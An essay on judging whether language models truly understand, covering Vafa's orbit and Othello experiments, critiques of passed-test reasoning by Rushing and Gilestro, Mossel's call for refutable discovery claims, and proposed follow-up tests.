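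In the 17th century, Kepler predicted orbits by treating them as ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation later explained why orbits are elliptical, and it also applies to falling objects and tides. To find out whether a model that could predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the force on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly.

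They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. According to Newton, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas did not include distance, and one was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The search program did not cause these errors, since it recovered Newton's law on every sample from the output of a comparison model that Vafa and colleagues had given the true masses, positions and velocities.

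They found something similar with Othello. A model they trained to output the board after a list of moves often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The models seem to track enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was all their original training rewarded.

The orbit model's score was good evidence that the model could predict orbits in new solar systems, which is a fairly general ability. But it was poor evidence that the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, because Kepler showed that orbits can be predicted without it.

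### Whether the orbit model was too small

Vafa's transformer had 109 million parameters and Llama 3.1 70B has about 640 times as many, so a proponent of scaling can object that a larger model might have found the law. The experiment doesn't rule this out, and Vafa doesn't claim that it does. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), he says the question is only whether models have done it so far: "we're not asking are they capable, or can they, or will they".

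Some evidence suggests that size was not the main problem. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way Vafa's team presented the data. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, the model therefore treated two neighbouring positions as no more related than two at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only roughly where each bin lies, and without accurate positions it can't work out distances. In simpler experiments, using fewer bins helped models learn the positions much more accurately, while giving each token a longer vector barely helped.

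Liu and colleagues then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many earlier positions they could use. Using probes, they found that with 100 earlier positions, the activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the activations encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give a planet's location and velocity, which together with the force determine its next position. Fitting an ellipse well takes many more points.

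The transformer that used more positions predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. A tester who compared the two models only on their predictions would have chosen this one, even though it encoded force less accurately.

This is evidence that the layout of a model and its data can determine what the model learns, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about size. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the problem, and a probe can find information that a model never uses. Neither team's results show what a transformer with tens of billions of parameters would learn from the same orbits.

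### Whether a pass can count for nothing

Examples like these lead some critics to say they would ignore passed tests unless there were a theoretical reason to take them seriously, because people readily see minds in things that have none. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in the work of Bender and Koller and of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. For Bender and Koller, the theoretical reason would be "symbol grounding", a connection between a system's words and the things they refer to.

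The crudest version of the rule, in which failing a test lowers our confidence but passing it doesn't raise it, is inconsistent. Our confidence before a test should equal the average of what we expect it to be afterward, so if a failure would lower it, a pass must raise it. Rushing therefore considers a more careful version, in which a pass makes no difference until we know whether the system has grounding.

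Suppose that a critic assigns these chances that a system understands language:

| | If it passes the test | If it fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| With grounding | 80% | 60% |
| Without grounding | 40% | 20% |

A pass raises the chance of understanding by 20 percentage points in both rows. The critic also holds that a pass makes no difference to that chance if we don't know whether the system has grounding. Both can be true only if systems that pass are less likely to have grounding than systems that fail. For example, if 20% of those that pass have it and 70% of those that fail do, the chance of understanding is 48% either way. Rushing proves that the rule must lead to a result like this. It would mean that a dustbin, which fails the test, is more likely to have grounding than a student who passes.

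These numbers are consistent with the laws of probability, but Rushing objects that they conflict with the critics' own causal belief that grounding helps a system answer well.

Rushing argues that a milder rule, on which a pass is only very weak evidence, has much the same problem. To avoid it, a critic would have to say that a pass makes even less difference among systems with grounding, or among systems without it, than it does overall. Rushing thinks most cases won't be like this, but it seems close to what many critics believe. Suppose that, as one would expect, grounding is slightly more common among systems that pass (6%) than among those that fail (5%). With grounding, the chance of understanding is 90% after a pass and 30% after a failure. Without grounding, it is 2% after a pass and 1% after a failure. If half of all systems pass, a pass raises the chance of understanding from about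 5% to about 7%.

Rushing's argument therefore works against critics who say that passed tests provide no evidence, but not against those who say they provide only weak evidence until we know more about the mechanism. Rushing recommends asking how likely the behaviour would be under each plausible account of how the system works, and revising our confidence in those accounts when the behaviour is surprising.

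### What "real understanding" adds

Critics sometimes accept that a model does everything a person with a given ability would do, yet deny that it "really" understands. Gilestro objects that this denial often has no consequences that anyone could check. Suppose a system with real understanding and one without it would be equally likely to pass every test and to show every internal mechanism that researchers might find. Then no evidence can give anyone a reason to change their mind about whether a model really understands.

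Science includes many things that nobody can see directly, such as electrons and genes, but each affects what we should expect to observe. Gilestro asks critics to say what difference real understanding would make. They should name a test that someone could run, accept the same result as evidence in a person or an animal, and commit themselves before they know the result.

Researchers on animal intelligence have met this standard. In one experiment that Gilestro describes, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar water. When tested alone, they rolled the ball nearest the target, although they had watched a bee move one further away. This answers the objection that they merely copied what they saw, because a bee that only copied would have chosen the ball further away.

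The orbit experiment also tests a falsifiable claim. The model predicts orbits almost perfectly, but Vafa and colleagues claimed that it had not learned Newton's law. They predicted that the forces it outputs would not follow one law from sample to sample. A larger model could prove them wrong by outputting forces that follow the inverse-square law every time.

Gilestro's charge therefore applies to critics who can't name any such test, but not to someone who doubts that a model will succeed on a particular kind of untested case. Gilestro also limits the argument to intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and leaves open whether a system with that ability is conscious.

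### Claims of discovery that outsiders cannot check

Rushing and Gilestro challenge people who doubt language models, and the mathematician Elchanan Mossel asks for the same discipline from people who make claims in the models' favor. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argues that reports of language models discovering new science are not rigorous scientific claims, because nobody outside the company involved could refute them.

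To show that a model's result was not new, a critic would have to search the training data, which companies keep private. Even a critic with access might miss the result if it appeared in another language or in different terms. Companies also update their models continually, so a critic may be unable to repeat the experiment on the same system. Companies rarely publish the full record of what people typed, which makes it hard to tell whether an idea came from the user or the model. Without a record of the failed attempts, or an estimate of what the same researchers would have achieved alone, nobody can judge how much the model helped.

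"Not refutable" is a little too strong, because finding the same proof in an old journal would refute the claim that the model discovered it first. But outsiders have no practical way to search for an earlier proof. This matters little for a machine-checked proof of a famous open problem, and much more for an obscure lemma that nobody had bothered to publish in exactly that form.

Mossel wants researchers to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model itself and all the prompts. Leading companies are unlikely to agree, since the model and the data are what they sell. But they could meet part of the demand while giving up much less, by keeping a frozen copy of the model for independent researchers to use, publishing the prompts and a list of the problems the model failed, and letting an outside body search the training data on request.

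If critics who say a model lacks real understanding must name a result that would change their minds, companies that claim a model can do original science should too. A company could say in advance how many problems on a list of open ones it expects the model to solve, and let someone else choose the list and run the model.

### What would settle the question

To find out whether a model that passes multiplication tests has a general procedure for multiplying, researchers could look inside the model for the procedure it uses, work out where that procedure would fail, and test those cases. If they found a stored table of products for numbers up to 999, they would learn more from a few four-digit questions than from a million three-digit ones.

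To test the objection that the orbit model was too small, researchers could train transformers with 100 million, one billion and ten billion parameters on the same orbits, with both long and short histories, and give each one the force test. If the forces approached a single inverse-square law as the models grew, Vafa's result would look like a limitation of small models. If the larger models predicted orbits better but their force formulas still differed from sample to sample, size would not be the explanation. Running the same test on Liu's short-history transformer would show whether a model that encodes force can also use it on a new task.

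For a broad ability such as reasoning, researchers could use Freiesleben's network to make forecasts. They would choose 20 tasks that the theory counts as reasoning and several that it doesn't, and publish the correlations they expect. When a new model came out, they would test it on ten of the reasoning tasks, using problems written after its training, and predict its scores on the other ten. They should compare these predictions with a simpler forecast based on the model's average score across all kinds of task. If the reasoning scores predicted the remaining ten no better than that average did, the tests would show that the model is good at many things, but not that it has a separate general ability to reason.
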